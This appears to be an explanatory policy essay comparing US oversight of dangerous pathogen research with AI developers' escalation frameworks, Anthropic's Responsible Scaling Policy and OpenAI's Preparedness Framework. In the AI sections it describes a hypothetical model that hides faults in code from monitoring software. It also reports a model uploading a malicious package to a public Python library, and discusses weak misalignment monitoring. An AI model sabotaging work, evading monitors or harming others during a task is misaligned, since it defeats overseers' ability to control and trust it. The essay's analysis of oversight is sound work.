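NIH's response was also unusual. The Intercept and two biosecurity researchers collected more than 5,500 pages of accident reports that institutions sent to NIH between 2004 and 2021. The reports describe hundreds of accidents, including some human infections. NIH officials answered many with a short thank-you email and asked for corrective action in a few cases. The Intercept found no other case in which they threatened to withhold funding. Moritz thought NIH had overreacted because of the public controversy over Kawaoka's research, but an NIH official denied this. Her explanation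 is plausible given how mildly NIH responded to other accidents, though the quarantine plan did have a gap. Rocco Casagrande, whose firm has advised NIH on such research, complained that nobody could tell what standard the agency was applying.

City officials, state officials and NIH heard about the needle accident promptly. The public heard about one of the accidents 18 months later and about the other only in 2021. Scientists and officials spent much of that time arguing over whether laboratories could do this kind of work safely, and most of them did not know that one of the two laboratories at the centre of the argument had had accidents.

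### A trigger for misuse

On 29 March 2012, as the NSABB met to reconsider the two bird flu papers, the government released its *Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research of Concern*, which required agencies that fund biology to review their current and proposed projects for dual-use research of concern (DURC). The agencies had 60 days to count the projects that might qualify and 90 days to report which ones did and how they were managing the risks.

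A second policy, *United States Government Policy for Institutional Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use* (2014), extended the duty to universities and other research institutions when it took effect in September 2015. It applied to any U.S. institution that received federal money for life sciences and worked with a listed agent, even if the money for that project came from elsewhere. The government encouraged institutions without such federal money to follow the policy but did not require them to.

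Both policies used the same two lists as triggers. The first contained 15 agents and toxins: highly pathogenic bird flu, the reconstructed 1918 flu virus, Ebola, Marburg, two forms of the smallpox virus, foot-and-mouth disease, the cattle disease rinderpest, the bacteria that cause anthrax, plague, tularaemia, glanders and melioidosis, and botulinum toxin along with the bacteria that produce it. The second list contained seven effects that an experiment might have on an agent or its hosts:

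1. making the agent more harmful;
2. disrupting immunity to it or weakening a vaccine against it;
3. making it resistant to treatment or harder to detect;
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread;
5. changing which hosts or tissues it can infect;
6. making a host population more susceptible to it;
7. creating or re-creating an extinct or eradicated agent.

Suppose a scientist in 2016 wanted to study how bird flu might come to spread between mammals. She would see that the virus was on the list of covered agents and flag the project to her institution's review committee. The committee would then use a three-step test, which NIH set out in slides for researchers, to check whether the project involved a listed agent, whether it aimed to produce a listed effect, and whether it met the definition of dual use research of concern (DURC). The first two steps were close to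 a checklist, but the third required judgement because the committee had to decide whether someone could directly misapply the results to pose a significant threat with broad consequences.

The institution had 30 days from the committee's review to notify the agency paying for the work. If the project was DURC, the institution had 90 days to send the agency a draft plan for reducing the risk. The plan could change the design of the experiment, tighten security, or require the committee to review the work again as results came in. It could also set out in advance how, when and to whom the scientist would communicate her findings. If none of this was enough, the agency could classify the research, refuse to fund it, or ask her to redact her paper.

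The new rules would have caught both H5N1 projects when the scientists proposed them, giving everyone years to think about publication. But the government still had no way to share sensitive results only with the people who needed them. The NSABB's plan for redacted papers had failed for that reason. Redaction was still voluntary, and according to a footnote in the 2012 policy, restricting publication could have consequences under export-control law.

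The lists were also better suited to the H5N1 crisis than to future ones. The 15 agents did not include the mouse virus that researchers accidentally made deadlier in 2001, or any coronavirus. The U.S. Government acknowledged that research outside the lists might also be DURC, and it let institutions choose to review it.

### The federal review of enhanced pathogens

In 2014 the government also stopped funding research that could make a pathogen capable of starting a pandemic, which halted Kawaoka's work on transmissibility. Three years later it replaced the moratorium with a framework called P3CO. Before the government funded a project that involved modifying a potential pandemic pathogen, or that could reasonably be expected to create one, a panel at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) would examine it.

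Few projects reached the panel. HHS said it had reviewed three by late 2022, according to The Intercept. In 2021, The Washington Post searched NIH's grant database and found eight that appeared to warrant review. If the newspaper was right, at least five projects that should have been reviewed under the framework were not.

The funding agencies were responsible for some of the trouble. In 2016, officials at the NIH institute that had funded the H5N1 studies noticed that the moratorium then in force might cover a proposal from EcoHealth Alliance, a US nonprofit that studied bat coronaviruses with the Wuhan Institute of Virology. They let the organisation write a rule to govern its own work instead of insisting on changes to make the research safer. In 2022 the same institute complained that scientists at Boston University had made a hybrid of the virus that causes Covid-19 without asking for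 approval. Researchers not involved in the experiment replied that the guidance on when to ask was unclear.

The panel also worked in private. It allowed the bird flu transmissibility experiments to resume, provided the laboratory took extra safety measures. HHS did not announce the decision, the measures or the panel's reasoning, and the public found out in 2019 only because someone told a journalist.

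Evidence about the IBCs themselves is harder to find. The accident reports that The Intercept collected cover only what institutions chose to report, so they contain little about what a committee missed or a laboratory kept quiet. Gillum, Knight and Vogel (2025), in *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives*, cite earlier research which found that eminent scientists often resist safety requirements, and that hierarchy and relationships within an institution can affect whether compliance is real or merely symbolic. These findings are a reason to worry about the committees, but they don't show how often committees fail.

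A better measure may now be possible because NIH has required institutions to post their IBC minutes since June 2025 (University of Maine, 2025). Previously, members of the public had to ask for them. Anyone can now compare how different committees treat similar projects, though the minutes won't cover projects that nobody brought to a committee.

### From the 2024 policy to the end of 2026

In May 2024 the US government combined its rules on dual-use research and enhanced pathogens into a single policy, to take effect a year later. That October Gillum and colleagues held a two-day workshop with 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and scientists who would have to apply it. The participants supported the policy's goals but found it badly written. It left key terms undefined, and the funding agencies had not explained what inspections or risk plans should involve. One participant said that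 the people responsible for the policy "literally don't know how to apply this". The organisers invited participants through professional networks, so their views may not be typical.

The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but that same month President Trump issued Executive Order 14292, which called for a replacement. The order also suspended federal funding for research that might count as "dangerous gain-of-function", which roughly means making a pathogen more dangerous. The White House promised new rules within a few months. In September, Reason (2025) reported that the deadlines had passed with no new rules, and that NIH still seemed to be funding some risky virus research.

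The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, came out on 20 July 2026. It repeats the seven effects from 2012 almost word for word but drops the list of agents, so it can apply to any microbe or toxin. An experiment counts as dangerous gain-of-function if it is meant to produce, produces or has a substantial risk of producing one of the effects and could have "significant negative societal consequences". The government will not fund such experiments at all, whereas in 2012 they needed a review and perhaps a plan.

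Scientists must state in writing, with every application for federal money, whether their research meets or might meet the definition. If it might, a committee at their institution helps them write an assessment of the risks and benefits, and the project goes to a new federal review body, which should give its recommendation within 90 days. Research "might" meet the definition only if relevant experts would expect the outcome with "a non-trivial likelihood", which excludes results that are technically possible but highly unlikely. This is a sensible attempt to set a threshold, although two experts could easily disagree about what is trivial.

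A scientist whose results unexpectedly seem to fall under the ban must stop at once and notify the institution and the funder within 24 hours. The scientist and the institution can lose their current federal funding, and become ineligible for more for up to five years, for failing to recognise and report such a result. The ban does not cover purely computational research, even when scientists use it to design new biological agents, unless it involves a country or organisation that the government considers a security concern. The White House plans to convene a group to monitor work that combines biology and AI.

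None of this was fully working by the end of 2026. Under NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), agencies had 90 days to set up the review body, until 18 October, and 120 days to publish their guidance, until 17 November. Another passage allows 180 days for guidance, which would run to mid-January 2027. Neither the body nor NIH's guidance seems to have appeared by early December. The projects that NIH paused in 2025 stay paused until both exist.

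*美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu, reports that about half of the 40 paused projects concern tuberculosis. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can treat it, so it is an unlikely source of a sudden pandemic. Some of the paused work was on antibodies and had no direct connection to a pathogen. Pausing a project by default makes sense while somebody reviews it, but there has been nobody to review these, and the scientists have waited well over a year for a decision that may turn out to be easy.

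IBCs still follow the existing guidelines, but NIH wants to replace these as well. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) invited views on a draft until 19 October. The new rules would cover unmodified human pathogens as well as modified organisms, which would close one of the gaps in the current ones. NIH (2026) also proposes letting a single IBC member approve some kinds of low-risk research. Institutions would no longer have to tell NIH about less serious accidents, but they would have to post every accident report on a public website, including those not sent to NIH. Under that rule, the public would not have had to wait years to learn about the Wisconsin accidents.

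### What the critics say

All of these systems rely heavily on scientists to flag their own work. Someone who wants a grant has a motive to read the definitions narrowly, and even an honest scientist may not foresee how a criminal could misuse the work. Scientists probably still have to take the first step, because nobody else knows the project as well or sees a surprising result as early, so it matters whether anyone checks their judgment. The 2012 policy had funders review proposals and progress reports themselves. Under the 2026 policy, funders must again look for projects that scientists failed to flag, and the review body may audit at most 25% of the statements in which scientists say that their work is not covered.

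The new penalties are meant to make up for this, but they apply to failing to recognise dangerous research as well as to hiding it. Because the definition is also vague, a cautious scientist has good reason to flag harmless projects or avoid the subject. In the article that Huxiu republished, Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, says the policy is meant to have a chilling effect on all infectious disease research.

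Critics also object that the committees consist largely of the scientist's colleagues. On an IBC of the minimum size, three of the five members can work for the institution. The conflict rule keeps them away from their own projects but not from those of a friend, or of a famous professor whose grants support the department. The institutional committees in the 2026 policy need five members with expertise and no conflicts of interest, but the government only encourages institutions to include people from the local community. (OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has no outside members either.)

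Local experts' knowledge of the work is a good reason to let a committee judge how to do an experiment safely, but a weaker reason to let the same committee decide how much risk other people should accept. This knowledge is the usual defence of local review, and the U.S. Government gave it as its reason for involving institutions in 2014. People on the spot know the equipment and the staff, and they can tell when a written precaution will not work in practice. At Wisconsin they responded to both accidents within hours. But it took an outsider to notice that their quarantine plan was wrong for a serious exposure, and the researcher's family and neighbours would have borne much of that risk.

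NIH is not a fully independent overseer, though, because it pays for much of the research it oversees. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, saw a similar conflict of interest in NIH's power to appoint the NSABB's members, and Ebright has argued that nothing will improve while oversight is advisory and sits inside a funding agency. One model for independent oversight is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees every US facility that handles radiological materials, whoever pays for the work. NIH's control of funding does give it leverage, and a threat to use it made Wisconsin change its policies in six weeks. But NIH seems to have made that threat only once in 18 years, and its conflict of interest may help explain why so few projects reached the P3CO panel.

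The 2026 policy only partly separates the two roles. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a summary from ASPR, the HHS office for emergency preparedness, describes the new review body as independent. However, the funding agencies will set it up, and its recommendations to them will inform their decisions. The body will have to name its members and report publicly each year on its recommendations, which is more than the P3CO panel did.

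The hardest choice is between a list and a general definition. Two people can easily agree on whether a virus is on a list, but a list omits dangers its writers did not foresee. A general definition covers new dangers but creates uncertainty about almost everything else. ASPR calls the 2026 policy "a single, clear standard", but according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), even some scientists who want tighter regulation fear that its vague wording will make the rules harder to follow. The article on Huxiu also quotes the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight and thinks the policy could prove too loose or too strict in practice.

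How much this matters depends on how many projects the rules cover. Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist at the Pasteur Institute who supported restrictions after the H5N1 papers, argued that dangerous experiments are such a small part of biomedical science that limiting them does little damage to the rest. That was a fair description of a policy that listed 15 agents and affected very few NIH projects, but it is less clearly true of one that covers every pathogen. The experts in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) worry that the new restrictions will leave the country less prepared for outbreaks, and the paused tuberculosis projects suggest that ordinary research is already being disrupted. A short list that always triggers a review, together with a duty to ask about anything else that looks similarly dangerous, would probably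 catch most of the same risks and interrupt less work, although someone would need to be able to answer those questions within days.

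## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote its own escalation rules in a voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, whereas biologists work under rules that governments and funders wrote. The company published the first version in September 2023 and rewrote the policy completely in February 2026. The current text, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July and was the fifth version in less than five months.

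Version 3.4 sets four capability thresholds. The first two concern chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the first if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons, and the second if it can substitute for the rare experts needed to design new ones. The third covers models that people trust with so much sensitive work that sabotage could do lasting damage. The fourth covers models that automate or greatly speed up research, especially AI research.

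### From a test result to a decision

Suppose an Anthropic researcher is testing an unreleased model that the company uses internally, and finds that the model can insert faults into code without the monitoring software detecting them. This finding is relevant to the sabotage threshold, so it should appear in a Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months to explain the dangers of its models and its reasons for continuing despite them.

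Anthropic's experts assess the danger a model poses and draft a report. Colleagues then look for weak methods and missing evidence, and Anthropic usually asks some trusted outsiders to do the same. The draft and the comments go to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), who decide whether the assessment is good enough and what to do with the model. They send the report, their decision and the staff's comments to the Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust only after they have decided.

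The Trust elects a majority of Anthropic's directors. Its trustees may not directly hold company stock, according to Fortune's account of Anthropic's October 2026 filing to go public, so they have less to gain from a release than almost anyone else involved. Since April 2026 the Trust has also been able to demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs its approval of the reviewers. But in most cases the Trust has no vote on whether to release a model.

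The exception concerns "marginal risk", the danger a model adds beyond what other companies' models already pose. If three rivals had released models that could help someone make a weapon, Anthropic could argue that a fourth would add little risk, however dangerous it was. When this argument plays a major role in the case for going ahead, the Board and the Trust must approve the Risk Report. Anthropic must also compare its safeguards with its rivals' and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

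An extra check makes sense here because a company can usually find a rival that is behaving worse. But someone has to decide whether the argument plays a "major" role, and Anthropic has the RSO interpret the policy. An executive who wanted to avoid a vote could base the report on a different argument and mention competitors only in passing.

Version 3.4 has no rule that suspends use of a model during the experts' assessment. The RSO has to approve relevant decisions to develop or deploy a model, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on the review that comes before internal deployment. But the model in the example is already in use.

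At least 200 employees see the final report without redactions, which matters because they can object if the public version is misleading. Until July, all staff with regular security clearance were entitled to see it, but Anthropic decided that some of the material was too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company.

### The 30-day duty

A finding could wait up to six months for the next regular report, so Anthropic promises to publish a separate analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose much greater risks than any model it has publicly analysed. The promise covers risks from sabotage and automated research. It excludes chemical and biological weapons, presumably because the risks from those weapons grow mainly when many people can use a model, although a thief could also misuse a stolen internal model.

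The publication deadline runs from the date Anthropic makes its determination, and there is no deadline for making one. If the experts took ten weeks to agree on what a test meant, the public could hear about it more than three months after the researcher first saw the result, and Anthropic would still have kept its commitment. The 2026 US pathogen policy requires biologists to report an unexpected result within 24 hours and stop work at once, whereas Anthropic only has to publish.

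### How version 3 changed the promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opened with a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" until safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. This commitment did not depend on what other companies did.

Version 3.0 replaced it with two sets of measures for each threshold. Anthropic plans to take the first set itself and recommends the second, more demanding set for the whole industry. For a model that automates AI research, for example, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access could not use the model to help cause a catastrophe. Anthropic will work towards these recommendations but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally" because the least careful companies would then set the pace. It gives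 the same reason for not pausing alone.

Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations, both involving models past the automated-research threshold. The first is when it is clearly ahead of every competitor and cannot yet make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The second is when all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures and it has not yet matched them.

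Neither promise applies when several companies are similarly advanced and at least one is careless. Anthropic considers this situation likely and wrote the new version to deal with it. In that case, it would "strongly consider" pausing. In version 3.1, Anthropic made explicit that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should.

A company has some reason to drop an absolute promise it no longer expects to keep, but this change also shifted the burden of proof. Under version 2.2, Anthropic needed adequate safeguards before it could continue, whereas now someone who wants it to stop will usually have to persuade two executives.

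### Reporting a breach of the policy

Anthropic has a separate channel for people who think it has broken the policy, and it published the channel's rules in December 2025. AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, explained that reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), and that people who wanted to stay anonymous could use NAVEX, a commercial hotline service. The channel also seemed to be open to research partners and organisations that test Anthropic's models. AIWI stressed that this was not a complete whistleblowing policy. Anthropic handled other misconduct, including some violations of the law, under unpublished policies.

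A new text followed in February 2026, and Anthropic published it on 24 March. It gave staff more people to report to, including an executive outside the chain of command of the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO). Complaints about the RSO go to a Board member, as under a similar rule in version 2.2.

The Board also hears more than it used to. In December 2025, the RSO had to give it regular updates on substantial cases and overall trends. Now it gets a quarterly update on all reports, including those Anthropic could not substantiate, so nobody can dismiss a string of complaints without the Board learning of them. If Anthropic substantiates a report that involves a material safety risk, it must notify the Board promptly and may tell the public.

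The February text also lets employees ask informally whether something might be a breach. Such a conversation does not count as a "report" and starts no investigation. People probably ask more freely when a question cannot lead to an investigation of a colleague. But an employee may leave the conversation believing they have reported the problem, when nobody has to investigate or tell the Board. Whoever takes the question could prevent this by asking whether the employee wants to make a report.

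### An alarming result that breaks no rule

The noncompliance channel does not cover the researcher's finding that a model could hide faults in code. Tests are meant to reveal worrying behavior like this, so finding it is not a breach.

In practice the researcher would probably tell a manager or post the result in a Slack channel, and in a healthy company that would usually be enough. But version 3.4 does not require the researcher to tell anyone. It names nobody who must receive the result and sets no time limit for dealing with it. Anthropic as a company promises to put "significant effort" into looking for evidence of risk and sharing what it finds, but the policy does not make this any particular employee's job.

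If the manager thinks the result is a fluke, the researcher can raise it again in comments on the next Risk Report. These comments are probably a dissenter's best protection, because they go to the executives and then to the Board and the Trust, but the next report may be months away. The researcher could also go public, though few people would do that over one odd test result, even though Anthropic does not let non-disparagement agreements stop staff from raising safety concerns and the law protects some whistleblowers.

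Anthropic could close most of this gap with a short rule. Anyone who sees a result that might bear on a threshold would tell the RSO and one other named person within two days, whether or not anybody had broken the policy. The second person matters because one busy or sceptical executive could otherwise overlook or dismiss the warning.

### The stronger safeguards of May 2025

Earlier versions of the policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under the third level, ASL-3. Anthropic could not rule out, as it had for earlier models, that the model could significantly help someone with basic training make a chemical or biological weapon. It had not concluded that the model could do this, but it applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution while it continued testing.

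ASL-3 includes classifiers, which are separate programs that block dangerous requests and answers, with exemptions for users Anthropic trusts. The company also pays people to find ways around the classifiers and guards the model more closely against theft. It had published its plans for these safeguards in October 2024, seven months before it needed them. That preparation made it much easier to act on uncertain evidence, because Anthropic could release Opus 4 with the safeguards and nobody had to argue for cancelling the release.

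Eight days before the release, however, Anthropic had narrowed the standard. Version 2.2 excluded sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee set on stealing the model, from the threats that ASL-3 security has to withstand. Anthropic argued that the danger came mainly from large numbers of users getting past the classifiers and that very few employees could steal a model. This argument is reasonable, but a company that can change its own standard just before a deadline can make compliance easier.

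*Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes a lapse that Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 Risk Report. For eleven months, its bioweapon classifiers were off in exchanges with contractors who gave feedback on its models. They were therefore probably off when Anthropic published its first Risk Report in February 2026, and Anthropic downgraded that report's verdict in August.

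The danger was probably modest, because contractors are a smaller group than the public and their identities are better known. Anthropic also disclosed the lapse, as its policy requires. But it seems that for most of a year nobody who drafted, reviewed or approved its risk assessments noticed that a central safeguard was missing from millions of conversations.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of its hacking ability. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model only to selected organisations, which could use it to find and fix flaws in their own software. The research group Epoch AI later reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but could not tell how much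 better the model was at finding them in practice. Amodei wrote that the model had "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape".

Anthropic had a much easier task than the US officials who tried to restrict the bird flu papers, because customers reach its models through systems it controls. It could choose who used Mythos Preview and later withdraw their access, which is impossible with a paper that someone has already downloaded.

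The restriction also effectively ended on 9 June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. This gave defenders a head start of about two months. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) counts more than 33,000 serious flaws that defenders have found with Claude in widely used software, though it does not attribute them all to Mythos Preview.

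None of the policy's four thresholds covers hacking, so the policy did not require Anthropic to withhold the model. The company acted well, but a different chief executive, or the same one under more pressure, could have released the model without violating the policy.

### The automated-research threshold

Anthropic treats the automated-research threshold as met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also treats the threshold as met if it observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal rate and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. Doubling the rate means fitting two normal years of progress into one, which squares the yearly gain rather than doubling it. For example, if developers use three times as much computing power in a normal year and their methods become three times as efficient, the combined gain is ninefold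 (3 × 3 = 9). At twice that rate, the gain in one year would be 81-fold (9 × 9 = 81).

Anthropic has revised this definition twice since February. In July it specified that the threshold is not met if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be far slower without AI tools. The change makes sense because the threshold is meant to catch runaway acceleration. The revision took effect on 8 July, a week before the date of the August Risk Report's assessment of the company's models.

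That report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts that METR, which had access to the unredacted version, calculated that the report's figures implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. Nobody can estimate such an acceleration to within 2%, so on these figures whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold was a matter of judgement.

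On 10 November, as it prepared to sell shares to the public, Anthropic changed its answer and stated in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold. It based this on its general pace of progress and on forecasts for models it had yet to build, not on results from its current ones. Zinner compared the successive versions of the prospectus and found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages. Investors therefore learned of the change through a document that securities law required, and Anthropic seems to have issued no notice under its safety policy.

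One day earlier, Anthropic had published an assessment of its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, and concluded with some uncertainty that the model did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because one concerned a single model and the other a trend. But several duties in the policy depend on a particular model. The policy requires outside review of a heavily redacted Risk Report when the report covers a model past the threshold, and the 30-day duty applies to a specific internal model. Neither duty seems to apply when the company has met the threshold only by forecast. Anthropic told investors that it was still evaluating the implications and would report further.

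### The delay announced on 30 November

Twenty days later, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. The company wanted time to protect the model better against theft and to improve its alignment, or how reliably it behaves as its makers intend.

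Anthropic also took other steps alongside the delay. It moved more than 100 technical employees from work on making models more capable to projects such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company stopped the general release of new frontier models so that safety measures could catch up. Anthropic will also now wait 14 days before using a new model to improve future ones, according to *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026).

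The 14-day wait does the most to change how a warning would reach decision-makers, because it happens by default. For two weeks a new model cannot help build its successor, which gives testers time to look for problems before the company's research depends on it. A worried researcher would only have to ask for an extension, which is easier than asking executives to halt work already under way. Anthropic calls the wait an experiment, and its effect will depend largely on who can extend it and on what evidence.

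People disagree about how much the six-week delay matters. Amodei called it "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Both can be right, because six weeks may be a good part of Anthropic's lead, but its smaller-scale research and its rivals' work would continue during the delay. The forecasters would prefer to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

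Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted to hold itself to a higher standard. There had been incidents that year, including Claude Mythos 5 uploading a malicious package to a public library of Python code. Neither of the policy's promises to delay seems to have applied, since Anthropic was not clearly ahead of its rivals and could hardly be sure that all of them were safe. The decision was therefore discretionary, and the company was free to reverse it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit on AI standards, had criticised this approach in September, after Anthropic temporarily changed its pace. He told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" and "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

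### METR's staff and METR's reviews

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued that companies had to slow down, and he committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

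On 20 October, METR published its review of the August report's misalignment section. Its best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July, as Anthropic had said, but mainly because the models could not yet do enough damage and less because of the company's safeguards and alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

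If the risk is low because models are limited, it will rise as they improve. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 about three weeks after METR published the review.

The terms of access also limited what evidence METR could publish. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could state their main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers still have to take the central evidence on trust, much as the NSABB's members had to accept an intelligence briefing they could not test.

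The outside reviews also came late. Under version 3.4, reviewers receive a Risk Report around the time it goes to the Board and the Trust, after the executives have decided. Anthropic asks for comments within 30 days and hopes eventually to have them before the Board and the Trust see the report. METR published both of its reviews more than two months after the August report came out, so they could affect Anthropic's next decisions but not the ones the report explained.

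### Executives as judges in their own case

Amodei and the RSO decide whether Anthropic's models are safe enough, and both stand to gain financially if they decide yes. The company last announced a new RSO in October 2024, when it appointed Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026 after an offering that raised $81 billion, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026).

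David Karpf, a political communication scholar, argued in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (September 2026) that Amodei's moral concerns and his self-interest cannot be made to align. He noted that Amodei was very worried about the risks but not worried enough to delay the sale of shares. Karpf also objected to the comparison with bank examiners, who influence banks because a government can impose serious penalties. METR can embarrass Anthropic but cannot fine it or stop a training run.

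Anthropic accepts much of this. According to its policy, the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to judge every leading developer's safety arguments. In November Amodei proposed a law along these lines, which Ortutay reports would require testing by government agencies or licensed organisations. It would also block the training or deployment of models whose safeguards had not kept up with their capabilities. Amodei argues that in the meantime a careful company at the front leads others to be careful too, because they compete for the same recruits and customers. He says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission, and would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

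The restriction of Mythos Preview and the November delay both support his view that Anthropic is willing to make sacrifices. Even Mowshowitz (2026), a fairly severe critic, credits the company in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* with a "relatively strong (but I think still inadequate) safety culture". A law changing who decides would take time, but Anthropic could give the Trust a vote on every Risk Report now, without a law. The argument about rivals hardly applies, because a vote would take only days.

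The better defence of the present rule is that the trustees know less about the models than the executives do and might defer to them. That argument was stronger before METR had staff at Anthropic. The trustees could now read the draft report, the employees' objections and an outside assessment, then vote before the executives went ahead.

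## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and the Astra model

In August 2026 OpenAI applied the most serious level of its escalation procedure to a model for the first time. It released the model, Astra, four weeks later as GPT-6 Astra. Outsiders can follow the case almost day by day through several updates OpenAI published, though these contain only what the company chose to disclose.

The rules are in the *Preparedness Framework*, which OpenAI first published in December 2023 and rewrote in April 2025. The current version tracks three kinds of ability: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. OpenAI puts an ability on this list only if tests can measure it and it could plausibly cause severe harm that was not possible with the tools available in 2021. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to undo.

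### From the tests to the chief executive

Before a release, staff run the automated evaluations and compile a Capabilities Report, which includes anything odd that might change how someone reads the scores. The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), which can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for a deep dive. If the model has crossed one, the SAG also needs a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the model could cause severe harm once released, the protection against each, how well the protections work and how much risk is left. The SAG then recommends release, asks for more testing or advises that the protections are too weak.

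"OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. The Board's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and review decisions, and the Board can reverse them, but neither has to review a decision before it takes effect.

The SAG cannot block leadership's decisions. Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who makes its final decisions. Leadership can also act without the SAG, which cannot "filibuster". This lets the chief executive stop a dangerous training run without waiting for the group, but also release a model that the group has doubts about.

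The procedure works best for planned tests, because the results reach the SAG whether or not anybody is worried about them. A fast track lets OpenAI ask the SAG to handle reports of sudden dangers urgently, but the framework does not specify who may ask or how soon the SAG must answer. Drills would help show how fast the SAG can act, but in 2025 OpenAI gave them a lower priority and focused on continuously testing its safeguards.

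### High and Critical

Each kind of ability has two thresholds. A model at the High threshold significantly increases an existing danger, and one at the Critical threshold creates a new kind of danger with no real precedent. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the work of finding and exploiting useful flaws. It reaches Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

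- without human help, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems;
- given only a general goal, it can devise a new way to attack a well-protected target and carry out the attack from start to finish.

The thresholds also differ in when safeguards must be ready. OpenAI must secure a High model against theft while developing it, but most other protections can wait until release. A Critical model needs adequate safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. This makes sense for hacking, since a model that can break into hardened systems might also break into OpenAI's own.

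In April 2025, OpenAI had not yet determined what safeguards would be adequate for a Critical model, and it gave examples only for High. It promised to halt development if a model reached Critical, until it had set a standard for those safeguards, but it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside critique of the 2025 version, pointed out this gap at the time. It also objected that the High standard was too vague to be much of a commitment, because it requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which would describe the right safeguards for any danger. Its author expected OpenAI to do whatever its leadership wanted, and doubted that the SAG, the committee or the Board would object successfully.

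### From 6 August to 3 September

OpenAI evaluated Astra over a few days in early August. On the night of 6 August, it concluded from the results and experts' assessments that it could not rule out that the model had reached Critical in cybersecurity. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's previous models had reached only High.

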